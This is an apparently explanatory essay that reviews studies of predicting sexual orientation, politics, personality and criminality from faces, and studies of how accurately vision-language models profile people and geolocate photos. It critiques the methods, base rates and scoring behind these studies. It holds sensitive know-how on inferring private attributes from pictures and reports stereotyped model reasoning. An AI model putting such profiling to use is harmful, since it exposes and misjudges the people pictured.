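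There are good reasons to expect some link. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, describe three ways it could arise. Appearance may shape the mind. For example, if people treat a man with a large jaw as dominant, he may become more dominant. The mind may shape appearance through diet, drinking, smoking and habitual smiling. Or a third factor, such as genes, hormones or social class, may affect both. Twin studies attribute more than half of the variation in both facial features and political orientation to genes, though not necessarily the same ones. The researchers accept that some of these mechanisms may have a negligible effect, but it would be surprising if none had any.

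### Sexual orientation in dating photographs

The best-known study of this kind is Wang and Kosinski's 2018 paper on sexual orientation. They collected 35,326 pictures of white Americans from public profiles on a dating website and treated the orientation people gave there as correct. An existing face-recognition network turned each cropped face into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model learned which numbers tended to differ between gay and straight people.

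They measured accuracy with the AUC, or "area under the curve". The program gives each man a score for how likely he is to be gay, and the AUC is the share of randomly chosen pairs of one gay and one straight man in which the gay man gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect program 100%. The curve plots the share of gay men the program correctly flags against the share of straight men it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off score. An AUC of 81% means that the gay man scores higher in 81% of pairs, not that the program labels 81% of men correctly. Every test pair contains exactly one gay man, which isn't true of men paired at random from a crowd.

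The program's AUC was 81% for men and 71% for women with one picture per person, and 91% and 83% with five. People who judged the same photographs scored 61% for men and 54% for women. In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang describe the study as a warning. They say they built no new tool, and that the numbers produced by widely used face-recognition software already contain this information.

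Among the faces the program rated most likely to be gay, the men's were slightly more feminine and the women's more masculine. Kosinski and Wang link this to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormone levels in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the face. The Conversation points out that the theory is disputed, partly because it seems to revive old stereotypes. The note also reports that the lesbians in the sample wore less eye make-up and, like straight men, more often wore baseball caps. Style and facial structure therefore followed the same pattern, and we can't tell from it which of the two the program used.

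### Grooming, camera angle and expression

In the average faces that Wang and Kosinski published, the straight woman appears to wear eyeshadow and the lesbian does not, while the gay man has a trace of glasses. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, investigated whether habits like these could explain the result. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions. Straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians did. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people, and more often said they liked how they looked in them. Men attracted only to women were 35% more likely than other men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and 75% more likely among those under 31. Men attracted only to women were also 29% more likely to work outdoors. Sunlight is a simpler explanation for the darker skin of the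 average straight male face than testosterone, which Wang and Kosinski had suggested as a possible cause.

The three critics then built a program that used no pictures. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, it guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and chose at random if both or neither did. It was right 63% of the time. With six more questions, about things like lipstick, hair length and glasses, it was right 70% of the time, almost as often as the face program was with one photograph (71%).

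Grooming could therefore account for the result in women, though this doesn't prove that it did. The essay gives no such figure for men, for whom the face program did better. It does show that a real difference between groups can be of little use for classifying individuals. Women taller than 5 feet 9 inches were about twice as common among lesbians as among straight women (10% against 5%), yet guessing that the taller of two women was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

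A camera held low makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead shorter, and one held high does the opposite. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors argue that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below and straight women from above. As evidence, they note that the nostrils are more visible in the average straight man than in the average gay man.

Kosinski and Wang reply that the network was trained to recognise the same person across different pictures, so it should focus on features that stay the same. But according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, the researcher Tom White tested the same network and found that its output also varied with expression and pose. Using that output, one classifier could tell happy faces from neutral ones 92% of the time, and another identified every right-facing head in 576 test images. A program that uses this output could therefore be responding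 partly to a smile or a tilted head.

Tests of human judges also suggest that presentation matters. In one early study that used social media, people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy, but this fell to 52% with Facebook pictures posted by the men's friends. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a similar drop when people guessed strangers' social class, from about 57% accuracy with dating photographs to 51.5% with photographs taken under standard conditions.

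*Inferences About Sexual Orientation* (Cox, Devine and colleagues, 2015) examined the popular belief in "gaydar", a supposed sense for who is gay. The photographs of gay people tended to be of better quality than those of straight people, and once the researchers controlled for this, judges could not identify orientation from the faces. The judges readily guessed orientation from stereotypes about jobs and fashion, and they stereotyped more after reading that gaydar was real.

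These human results can't settle what a program could detect. Kosinski and Wang argue that faces may contain cues that people miss. Make-up and glasses can't easily explain one of their results, an accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women from the outline of the face alone. But camera angle, weight and expression can all change an outline. They also report that the program did about as well on Facebook pictures, but most people choose those pictures themselves too.

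Their last reply is that even if grooming explains everything, a program that detects orientation from grooming still threatens gay people's privacy, because many choices about style are unconscious. This is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that orientation is visible in the structure of the face.

### A replication with blurred faces

Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the experiment with 20,910 pictures from three dating websites, this time including people from many countries. One of the programs used a network similar to the original one, and another used only the positions of points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes. A third used pictures blurred until only 25 coloured squares remained. These are the AUCs for a single picture, with the earlier results for comparison:

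| Judge | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People (2018 study) | 61% | 54% |
| Network (2018 study) | 81% | 71% |
| Network (replication) | 68% | 77% |
| Positions of facial points (replication) | 62% | 72% |
| 25 coloured squares (replication) | 63% | 72% |

The replication confirms that a program can find some difference between dating pictures of gay and straight people. But the program did nearly as well with blurred pictures, which show almost nothing of the shape of the nose or jaw. Much of the difference may therefore come from lighting, make-up, skin tone or photo editing.

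Other differences between the two studies also count against a single biological signature. The original program did better on men, and the new one did better on women. Face outline was among the best predictors in the first study but among the worst in the second. The samples' different ages and ethnicities could explain some of these discrepancies.

The replication also has a flaw that the original study largely avoided by using a single dating website. The replication's straight people all came from one general dating site, while about nine in ten of the downloaded pictures of gay people came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for gay women. Leuner acknowledges that different sites may compress pictures differently, leaving traces that a program can detect. The sites may also have attracted people from different countries. A program could therefore score well by recognising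 the site instead of anything about the person.

Leuner found little support for some simpler explanations. Straight men had facial hair more often than gay men (57% against 44%), but accuracy barely changed when Leuner made the proportions equal. Glasses were equally common in both groups of men. The camera's vertical angle correlated only weakly with orientation (0.03 in men and 0.10 in women). Leuner had already discarded pictures taken from steep angles, so such angles can't explain the replication's results, though angle may matter more in ordinary selfies than these figures suggest. No single cue seems to be responsible, but many weak cues together could be.

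Leuner also ran the programs on portraits in which the three critics had changed their glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angle to fit stereotypes. Each program gave the same label to both portraits of each person. This is weak evidence that presentation doesn't matter, because there were only six pictures, taken in similar light against similar backgrounds. Kosinski and Wang list a second successful replication, from 2022, but its title, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, attributes the result to presentation.

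### Politics in controlled photographs

In 2021 Kosinski published a similar study of political orientation, using profile pictures of about a million people who had reported their own views. The AUC for telling liberals from conservatives was 72%, and 69% when the two people being compared were of the same age, gender and ethnicity. People had again chosen the pictures themselves, so the study was open to the same objections.

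The 2023 study was designed to answer them. The researchers recruited people at a private American university and used data from 591 of them, whose average age was 22. Everyone put on a black T-shirt, took off any jewellery, shaved any facial hair and wiped off make-up until a fresh wipe came away clean. They pulled back their hair, sat upright in front of a neutral background, relaxed their faces and looked straight into the same camera. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis chose the best picture of each person and cropped it to the face.

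The researchers scored each person's politics from their answers to five questions about voting and political attitudes. A face-recognition network turned each picture into 256 numbers, and a statistical model trained on everyone else's data used them to predict that person's score. After the researchers removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity from the political scores, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.22. Age, gender and ethnicity alone gave a correlation of 0.23, and adding the face raised it to 0.31.

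This is the best evidence that a face itself carries some information about politics. Nobody in the sample chose the clothes, the angle or the lighting, and the correlation's 95% confidence interval, from 0.15 to 0.30, is well above zero. Skin colour and eye colour did not predict political orientation better than chance, and neither did a program's estimates of the faint emotions left on people's faces. The correlation is much smaller than the 0.38 equivalent to the AUC from the million profile pictures. The researchers suggest that the smaller sample and the removal of self-presentation could both have contributed to the drop.

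Some confounds may remain. A face wipe can't undo eyebrow plucking, and the eyebrows and eyes were among the areas that affected the predictions most when covered. Three assistants judged participants' ethnicity, which was recorded only as "Caucasian" or not. Restricting the analysis to white people barely changed the results, but white Americans with different ancestries may differ slightly in both looks and politics.

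The clearest visible difference was that conservatives tended to have larger lower faces. Predictions based on this feature alone had a correlation of only 0.11 with actual political orientation. Kosinski and colleagues call such features stable, but that doesn't mean the features are inborn, since some of the mechanisms they propose work through diet and health.

They also report that people could judge the same photographs about as well as the program, with a correlation of 0.21. But a single person's rating of each face correlated with the truth at just 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 0.21 comes from averaging 11 ratings per face, which was possible for only 145 faces. With 12 ratings the correlation was 0.16, and with 13 it was 0.02, although very few faces had that many.

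Averaging ratings cancels out some individual errors, but unless those errors tend to run in opposite directions, it can multiply a correlation by at most the square root of the number of raters. For 11 raters, the limit is about 3.3, which would raise a correlation of 0.02 to only about 0.07. The rest of the increase must come from chance or differences between the faces. The raters also tended to agree with opposite statements about the same person, which the researchers attribute to inattention and the difficulty of the task. The evidence for the program is therefore much stronger than the evidence for human judges.

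To see whether the result held for other people, the researchers applied a model trained on the laboratory pictures to official portraits of 3,401 politicians from the United States, Britain and Canada. Its predictions correlated with party at 0.13 overall and at 0.08 in Britain. The correlation was positive within each gender and for both smiling and unsmiling faces. Because the link held in such a different setting, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one laboratory.

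However, voters on the right may prefer candidates who look conservative, so politicians' faces may reflect voters' tastes as well as the politicians' own views. This makes politicians an awkward test, and the researchers themselves raise the same problem about earlier studies.

Kosinski and colleagues compare their result with how well job interviews predict success at work (a correlation of about 0.20) and how strongly alcohol increases aggression (about 0.23). They think better images and larger samples would raise their own figure. They say the current correlation is too low to determine any one person's views, but argue that even crude estimates could make mass persuasion more efficient.

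### Personality, careers and trustworthiness

Studies of personality have found correlations of a similar size. Kachur and colleagues (2020) trained a program on pictures of about 12,000 volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire. Its estimates of the Big Five traits correlated with the volunteers' own answers at about 0.24 on average. The volunteers supplied the pictures, so the program may have learned the way conscientious people take photographs as well as the way they look.

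In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan, Niessner and Shue (2025) applied this approach to LinkedIn pictures of about 96,000 MBA graduates. The estimated traits helped predict graduates' business school rank, pay, seniority and later career progress. Their predictive power was comparable to that of race, attractiveness or educational background, and they were only weakly related to grades and test scores.

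The sample is large enough that these links are unlikely to be due to chance. But the study checks the estimates against careers, not the graduates' own accounts of their personalities, so it can't show that the program measured personality correctly. Faces also affect how employers treat people. In an article for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the psychologist Alexander Todorov writes that competent-looking chief executives aren't necessarily better at their jobs but are more likely to be highly paid. Trustworthy-looking borrowers also get loans more easily and at lower interest rates. A picture could therefore help predict someone's salary because employers like the face, even if it reveals nothing about the person's character. Success could also affect the picture, since a senior manager may pay for a better photographer.

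Trustworthiness is harder to check, because people rarely describe themselves as dishonest. Researchers instead use behaviour, such as whether someone returns money in an experimental game or has cheated on a partner. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of many such studies. Across faces, strangers' impressions correlated with actual trustworthiness at 0.14. A separate analysis of individual judges' accuracy gave 0.27, with higher accuracy for aggression and sexual unfaithfulness than for honesty or criminality. The researchers concluded that people's accuracy is real but modest, and unlikely to be of practical use.

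Both figures describe human judges, not image models, and the chatbot that preferred trustworthy-looking faces had only computer-generated people to judge.

### Criminality and the source of the pictures

The most striking accuracy figures come from studies of criminality, which have the least reliable labels. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) defends an experiment with ID photographs of 1,856 Chinese men. Wu and Zhang had labelled 730 of the men as criminals, and their best program classified 89.51% of the faces correctly.

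In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020), Bowyer, King and colleagues attribute this result to the sources of the photographs. The police supplied or published the criminals' pictures, while the other men's pictures came from the internet. Any consistent difference between the two sources would let a program separate the groups without learning anything about criminals' faces. The original paper also describes the "criminals" as convicted, but 330 of them were wanted suspects.

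Wu and Zhang answer some objections well. Readers had noticed that several of the non-criminals wore white collars, but the programs received only the faces. They also gave the pictures random labels, and the programs could not learn to tell those groups apart. This is good evidence that the programs had not just memorised a small sample. It doesn't rule out a difference between the sources of the pictures, because the sources matched the real labels but not the random ones.

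In their reply, the researchers also concede that most of the non-criminals' photographs came from organisations such as law firms and estate agencies, which had taken them for their websites. They could not control for social class, and they expect that accuracy would fall if they did. They call their use of court convictions as ground truth "a serious oversight". They also write that they aimed to find out whether a machine could learn people's first impressions, but the experiment could not test this because its labels recorded contact with the police, not strangers' opinions.

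Hashemi and Hall (2020) reported an even higher accuracy of 97%, using 5,000 police mugshots and 5,000 faces from other collections. According to Bowyer and his co-authors, the mugshots were printed photographs that had all been scanned with the same model of camera, while the other pictures were taken of live people with various cameras. The two sets also came in different file formats. The mugshots had always been black and white, while Hashemi and Hall had converted the others from colour.

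The sexes were also unbalanced. The mugshots included only 204 women, compared with 1,273 in the other group, so a program that labelled every man a criminal and every woman innocent would have been right about 61% of the time. Hashemi and Hall acknowledged that the different conditions "might have slightly contributed" to the result. They and the journal later agreed to retract the paper.

As a demonstration, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 pictures from a mugshot collection and the same number from a standard set of web photos of faces. A simple program that counts the directions of edges in a picture accurately told the two sets apart. This is not evidence of a criminal type, because the program only had to recognise which collection a picture came from.

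Their more basic objection is that "criminal" is not a stable fact about a face. They imagine five pictures of one man: before he ever thinks of committing a crime, while he is planning one, after committing it, in prison, and after his release. His face doesn't sensibly begin to count as criminal at any point in this series. Laws also differ between places and change over time, as they have for marijuana. A mugshot records an arrest, and police have arrested innocent people and peaceful protesters, including Martin Luther King Jr.

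Bowyer and his co-authors conclude that a program of this kind is bound to fail. Their examples show that a face can't reveal whether someone has broken the law, but they don't rule out a weak statistical link between appearance and convictions. Such a link could arise if poverty affects both, or if police and juries treat people with certain faces more harshly. A program that learned it would mislabel the effects of poverty or prejudice as criminality.

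*The Reanimation of Pseudoscience in Machine Learning and Its Ethical Repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) treats the new face studies as a revival of physiognomy. It argues that machine learning makes discredited ideas appear objective, and that the studies' unsound methods and social harms are connected. Kosinski and Wang accept that physiognomy was based on superstition and racist theories, but maintain that its main claim, that the face shows character to some extent, has turned out to be correct.

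The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. The controlled study of politics supports a weak average link between facial features and political orientation. Its correlation of 0.22 is far too low to judge an individual's character from their face, as physiognomists claimed to do. The criminality studies don't establish even a weak link, so the papers don't all deserve the same weight.

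### What the results mean for one person

Suppose a program looks for an attribute that 5% of people have. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the attribute whom it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of people without the attribute whom it correctly leaves alone, is also 80%. In a group of 1,000 people, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the attribute | 40 | 10 | 50 |
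| Do not have it | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged people, or about 17%, have the attribute. A flagged person is more than three times as likely to have it as someone picked at random, but a user who believes every flag will be wrong about five times in six.

A table like this can't use an AUC directly, because sensitivity and specificity depend on where the user sets the cut-off. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a program needs an AUC of about 88% to reach 80% on both measures. With an AUC of 81%, which Wang and Kosinski reported for men with a single picture, a program would reach about 73% on both. At a base rate of 5%, only about 13% of the men the program flagged would be gay.

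Critics objected that labelling every man straight would be correct more often than the program is. Kosinski and Wang agree, but answer that a program can still be useful for finding members of a rare group. In their example, the program ranks 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, using five pictures of each man, with an AUC of 91%. Gay men make up 47 of the 100 men with the highest scores, 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten.

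This is a real strength of ranking, and it explains their concern about privacy. A program that makes many mistakes across a crowd can still produce a fairly accurate short list. But the figures hold only if the program works as well on new pictures as on the ones in the study, and the short list leaves out most of the gay men. The researchers Gelman, Mattson and Simpson suggested a third answer for uncertain cases, which would mean that the program would not classify most of the people in the middle of the ranking.

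When an attribute is rarer, a larger share of positive results are wrong. Wu and Zhang did this calculation for their own program, using a sensitivity of 89%, a false-alarm rate of 7% and a crime rate of 0.36%. A man it flagged would have a 4.39% chance of being a criminal, so about 22 of every 23 flagged men would be innocent. This assumes the reported accuracy is correct, although much of it may have come from differences between the sources of the photographs.

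Personality and political orientation are matters of degree, so studies usually report a correlation instead of an AUC. One way to interpret a correlation is to ask how often a prediction puts someone on the correct side of the median, the point that divides the population in half. If the predicted and actual scores both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the answer is:

share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

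Here arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. The formula comes from plotting each person's two scores as a point on a chart, then rescaling the chart so that the points form a round cloud. Two lines through the cloud's centre, one for each score, separate high from low. The scores agree in two opposite wedges between the lines, and those wedges grow wider as r increases.

For a correlation of 0.2, arcsin(0.2) is about 0.201, and dividing by π gives 0.064. The guess is right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The same formula gives approximate figures for the results above:

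| Judgement | Correlation | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, one human rater | 0.02 | 51% |
| Trustworthiness, strangers' impressions | 0.14 | 54% |
| Politics, program with controlled photographs | 0.22 | 57% |
| Personality, program with volunteers' own pictures | 0.24 | 58% |
| Politics, program plus age, gender and ethnicity | 0.31 | 60% |

The figures for politics are rough, because most people in that sample were liberal and their scores did not follow a bell curve. A user could improve the odds only slightly by judging just the people with the most extreme predictions. With a correlation of 0.2, about 64% of the people in the top tenth of predicted scores would be above the median.

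## How often a model's profile of a person is right

The studies of faces gave a program one cropped portrait and one question. A profile like the ones from They See Your Photos uses the whole picture, including the furniture and the street outside, and makes a dozen claims at once. Checking those claims requires everyday pictures and facts about the people behind them. Few researchers have both, and their results differ so widely that an accuracy figure means little unless we know how the test worked.

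Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, ran the first test of this kind. They used pictures from Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms, and most of the pictures did not show the person who posted them. GPT-4V, the best of seven models, correctly inferred 77.6% of 554 facts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, collected ten photographs from each of 251 people. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 videos that 58 people in China had already published. Half of the videos were under 26 seconds long.

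The two later studies both tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes them easier to compare. These are the accuracy figures, in per cent, for five attributes:

| Attribute | GPT-4V, Reddit pictures | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten photographs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 94.5 | 90.7 | 77.7 |
| Home region | 87.0 | 86.3 | 25.2 |
| Age | 74.4 | 85.6 | 55.4 |
| Occupation | 77.4 | 81.0 | 31.0 |
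| Income | 46.3 | 79.1 | 19.4 |

The same model scored 79.1% on income in one study and 19.4% in the other, so the gap must come from differences in the people, pictures, questions or scoring.

### Who wrote the answer key

Tömekçe and colleagues studied each picture, searched the web where that helped, and wrote down whatever they could reliably infer about the person who posted it. In one example, a Green Bay Packers logo on a dormitory wall suggests that the room's occupant lives in Wisconsin. The researchers then read the person's last 100 comments and dropped any inference that the comments contradicted. Checking comments is weaker than asking people about themselves, which the researchers did not do, because someone who never mentions money can't contradict a guess about their income.

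The 77.6% covers only facts that a careful human investigator could work out from the picture. If the investigator could tell a kitchen owner's country from a photograph but not their job, the model was asked only about the country. Inventing a job for that owner would not have lowered its score. The figure therefore measures how often GPT-4V matched the investigator on questions the investigator could answer, which is easier than describing a stranger from any picture.

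More than half of the 554 facts concerned the owner's sex, where they lived or where they took the picture. The other 257 covered age, income, education, occupation and whether the owner had a partner, and GPT-4V got about 66% of these right.

Tömekçe and colleagues also marked some sensible answers wrong. Google's Gemini-Pro scored only 52.3% on sex, mostly because it often replied that a picture with nobody in it can't show anyone's sex. Still, rooms and belongings clearly hold a good deal of information. Only 9.7% of the facts came from pictures that showed part of a person, such as a hand or a reflection, and GPT-4V scored 76.4% on the other facts.

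In Zhang and colleagues' *SocialPersona*, the test that uses social media histories, models drafted the reference list of each person's interests and trained annotators corrected it without asking the users. When GPT-5.4 received up to 200 posts per person, 60% of the interests it named matched the list, but it found only 23% of the listed interests. The five other models had match rates of 36% to 55%. They tended to name one or two broad interests in an area where the list had three or four specific ones. The list itself could be wrong about a person, since people post about hobbies they later drop and may never mention others.

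Some researchers test models on invented people. *PAL-Bench* (2026) uses invented albums because a full test would need private facts, such as who appears in each picture, that researchers can't ethically disclose from real albums. In another synthetic test, *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), adding pictures to text raised the models' average score from 18.5 to 92.9 for sex, but only from 7.2 to 44.0 for age. These tests protect privacy, but they can't show how often models are right about real people. For example, a designer might decide that an invented person is a nurse and have a program draw her flat. If the program and the tested model reproduce the same stereotype of how nurses live, the model will guess her job correctly even if real nurses live differently.

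### Ten photographs chosen as hints

Liu and colleagues asked volunteers from 31 occupations about 12 attributes of themselves, including their income, health, daily routine, social activity and tendency to lead. The volunteers also gave their type on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 personality types. Four models that were asked the questions directly had average scores between 75.9% and 79.7%. A system in which several models divided the work scored between 84.7% and 90.5%. Personality type had the lowest score every time, at 54% to 59% with direct questions and 63% to 70% with the larger system.

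The choice of pictures probably raised all of these scores. The researchers told the volunteers to pick ten photographs that subtly reflected their attributes, so a nurse would look for pictures that hint at nursing and leave out unrelated ones. The team then checked that the pictures fitted the answers and discussed any inconsistencies with the volunteers. This is a reasonable way to catch careless answers, but it could also remove people whose pictures give a false impression, whom a model would get wrong. Some volunteers protected their privacy by supplying similar pictures that were already public. A public picture of an office may well look more typical of the job than the volunteer's own office does.

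The effect of removing pictures fits this explanation. In a test on 50 of the volunteers, Claude averaged 79.7% with ten pictures and 62.2% with five. Each picture may have held a different clue. Many pictures in an ordinary album repeat one another, so losing half of them might matter less.

The scoring was also generous. For age, region, occupation and personality type, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared each answer with the truth and awarded 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 point, so it graded its own answers as well as those of other models. A Myers-Briggs type has four letters, each with two possible values. If the grader gave a quarter of a point for every matching letter, random guesses would average 50%. On that assumption, the direct scores of 54% to 59% are only slightly better than guessing.

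Answers on a numerical scale also earned partial credit for near misses. Suppose people rate their tendency to lead from 1 to 5, equal numbers choose each rating, and each step of error loses a quarter of a point. A program that always answers 3 would get 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0.5 points for the five groups, an average of 70%, without looking at any pictures. If most people rate themselves near the middle, it would score even higher. An average of 79.7% therefore does not mean that four claims in five were right.

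Liu and colleagues also gave the same task to 50 people, who averaged 75.5%. They scored 67.5% on psychological traits, whereas individual raters in the controlled study of faces and politics did no better than chance. Liu's raters had much more to look at, but the hints and partial credit must also have helped. Because people and models saw the same pictures, comparing their scores is more informative than either score alone. The comparison suggests that the larger system, which scored 90.5%, was better than people at finding the hints, and it took less than a third of the time. Its errors were systematic, though, with Claude and GPT-4o too often placing people in higher social and economic categories.

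### Accuracy and the right to say "unknown"

The videos in the study by Zhang and colleagues are closer to what a stranger might find online, because the participants had already published them and nobody told participants to choose videos that contained hints. The participants knew the study's purpose, though, so some may have held back their most revealing videos. The researchers compared the models' answers with facts about each participant, and told the models to answer "unknown" when a video contained too little evidence.

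That option makes an accuracy figure hard to interpret on its own, because it covers only the questions that the model chose to answer:

share of all cases answered correctly = share answered × accuracy when answering

GPT-4o mini reached 76.9% accuracy on occupation, with 22 occupations to choose from, but it answered in only 3.5% of cases. Qwen-VL-Max answered about three quarters of the time and was right in 35.1% of its answers. The researchers also asked 60 people, who could say "unknown" too but never did so for occupation. For every 1,000 cases, these rates give:

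| | GPT-4o mini | Qwen-VL-Max | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 27 | 265 | 299 |
| Wrong | 8 | 490 | 701 |
| No answer | 965 | 245 | 0 |

GPT-4o mini, the more cautious model, correctly identifies a tenth as many occupations as Qwen-VL-Max but makes far fewer false claims. With one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong answer, GPT-4o mini would score 19 and Qwen-VL-Max −225. A test that ignored wrong answers would rank Qwen-VL-Max higher.

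The 76.9% may also overstate GPT-4o mini's performance, since it appears to come from the best single frame of each video. In the study's main results, the same model scored 45.0% on single frames and answered in 15% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have superhuman abilities, but their comparison is between people who answered every question and models that skipped the questions that were hard for them. If skipped questions count as wrong, people named the right occupation 30% of the time, Qwen-VL-Max 27%, and Qwen-VL-Plus, which rarely declined, 32%. For gender, people were right in 67% of cases and Qwen-VL-Plus in 61%. These totals understate the models' ability, because a model that had to guess would get some of its "unknown" cases right. A fair comparison would score people only on the videos that the model answered.

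Human guesses were a weak benchmark. People guessed that 16% of the video makers worked in marketing or sales, but only 2% did. They guessed relationship status correctly 47.6% of the time, and would have scored about 51.6% by answering "single" for everyone.

Income is one of the traits the models guessed poorly. They had to choose among six monthly income brackets, so a random guess would be right 16.7% of the time. Five of the 13 combinations of model and input that the study tested scored below that. Qwen-VL-Max got 18.4% on full videos, Claude 19.4% and the human judges 22.8%. Even 16.7% may be too low a baseline, since the brackets were probably not equally common and always choosing the most common one would then score higher.

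The best income result was 58.1%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received 15 frames per video and answered 29% of the time. This suggests that some videos do reveal income, but the same model scored 37.0% on full videos. All the percentages are also less certain than 508 videos might suggest, because one person could contribute up to 20 videos, and a lucky guess about that person's income could count many times.

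### Reasons that don't explain the answer

A user who can't check a guess about someone's job or income might look at the model's reasons instead. One video in the study showed stone railings and reflections in water in slow, low-angle shots. The model inferred from the gentle camera work that a woman had filmed it, because it associated that style with women who record the beauty of everyday life. It also inferred that she was single because no partner or relative appeared, although people with partners often film scenery without them.

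In another case, the model described the maker of a video about a shopping centre's air conditioning as a male engineer. An interest in machinery is fair evidence that someone is an engineer, but much weaker evidence that they are male. The model also estimated the person's income based on their visiting an expensive shopping centre without buying luxury goods.

The researchers' prompts may have encouraged some of this. One version included a sample answer about a picture of a shopping street. The answer attributed the picture to a woman because of a cartoon sculpture, a red scarf and a red envelope, and gave festive lanterns as a reason to think she was a student.

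To test the models' explanations, Zhang and colleagues asked which objects had contributed to each answer and by how much. They then obscured every object of one kind, such as all the televisions, and had the models answer again. For location, the model gave mobile phones a contribution of 92.9%, but hiding the phones raised its accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, so they had been misleading it. Models almost always cited the person as important, yet hiding the person made no significant difference to accuracy on education, relationship status, income or location.

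Some explanations were more accurate. Hiding people reduced accuracy on occupation by 7.2 points and on age by 5.9, and hiding televisions reduced accuracy on income by 5.0. Across objects, the contributions that models reported correlated with the measured effects at 0.71 for gender, but at only 0.35 for occupation and 0.17 for location. The measure records only changes in accuracy, so it misses changes from one wrong answer to another. If hiding a book changed a guess from "teacher" to "researcher" when the person was a lawyer, the book would seem to have had no effect.

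### Evidence for personality ratings

In *Perception or Prejudice*, Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 27 models rate people's Big Five personality traits from "very low" to "very high", using 1,104 clips from the ChaLearn collection of people talking to a camera. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched 64.1% of the reference ratings. The researchers compare this with the 20% expected from random guessing among five levels, but a program that always answered "medium" would match 47.5%. Eight of the 27 models did worse than that.

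The models also answered about five multiple-choice questions per clip on what the speaker did, such as when a slight change of expression occurred. Kang and colleagues looked at the clips where a model had matched most of the five ratings. The models got more than half of these questions wrong in an average of 51% of those clips. The rate was 69.7% for GPT-4o and 10.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer models can be much better at noticing behaviour.

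Kang and colleagues may go too far in describing the ratings in that 51% as lacking evidence. A model could detect a speaker's broad smile, use it in the rating and still fail a question about the exact second an eyebrow moved. Nor would a correct answer about the eyebrow prove that it had influenced the rating.

A program wrote the reference explanations after it had received the trait ratings, using behaviour that human annotators had confirmed. The behaviour is real, but the program linked it to the traits to justify ratings it already had. Those ratings are crowd workers' first impressions, not the speakers' accounts of themselves.

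### When several models agree

In *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) examined whether a claim is more trustworthy when several models make it. They used three small open models and 8,000 photographs. The models labelled whether a photograph revealed each of 67 attributes, without having to give the attribute's value, so "gender: present" meant only that someone's gender was visible.

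The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The models agreed most about age group (0.69), gender (0.68) and hair colour (0.65), all of which usually have visible signs.

Hrynenko and colleagues then looked for photographs in which all three models had marked an attribute as visible and the original human annotator hadn't. They inspected 50 such photographs for each of the top five attributes. For age group, the models were right in 64% of these cases, because the annotator had missed something. For gender, they were right in only 18%. All three models had detected gender in statues, drawings and dolls, and in people whose gender nobody could make out. They had also detected age groups in animals.

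Only about 380 of the 5,810 photographs on which the models agreed about gender were disputed. Still, these cases show that three models can make the same mistake. Models that learned from similar pictures and captions don't provide independent evidence, and looking at the photograph again can't settle a dispute about an attribute like religion or income.

### Where a picture was taken

Location is different because streets and landscapes contain real evidence of it, such as road signs, scripts, plants and building styles. These vary from place to place for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. A user can also check a model's answer against a map or other photographs of the place. The model's reasoning can also be checked, and *GeoRC* (2026) provides a benchmark for it.

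The security company McAfee tested two open models on 21,236 travel photographs. According to Light Stalking's *Removing Exif Data Is No Longer Enough*, one model identified the city and country in 91% of them and the other in 87%, without using location data stored in the files. McAfee has a commercial interest in showing such risks. Travellers also like to photograph famous places, so a picture of someone's back garden would probably be harder to locate. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* also demonstrates that current models can infer a location from a single photograph. The investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 location tests, in which a version of ChatGPT did best and Google Lens, a standard tool for the job, beat most of the other models. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that the group repeated the trial only two months later because new versions had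 come out.

In the Reddit pictures, GPT-4V identified at least the right country for 79.3% of the places shown but matched the full detail of the answer key, which often included a state or city, for only 34.8%.

A model can also correctly identify the beach where someone took a picture and still be wrong about where they live, because they may have been on holiday. Zhang and colleagues asked models where video makers lived, down to the district. Their best model declined to answer 70% of the time, and 45.1% of its answers were right.

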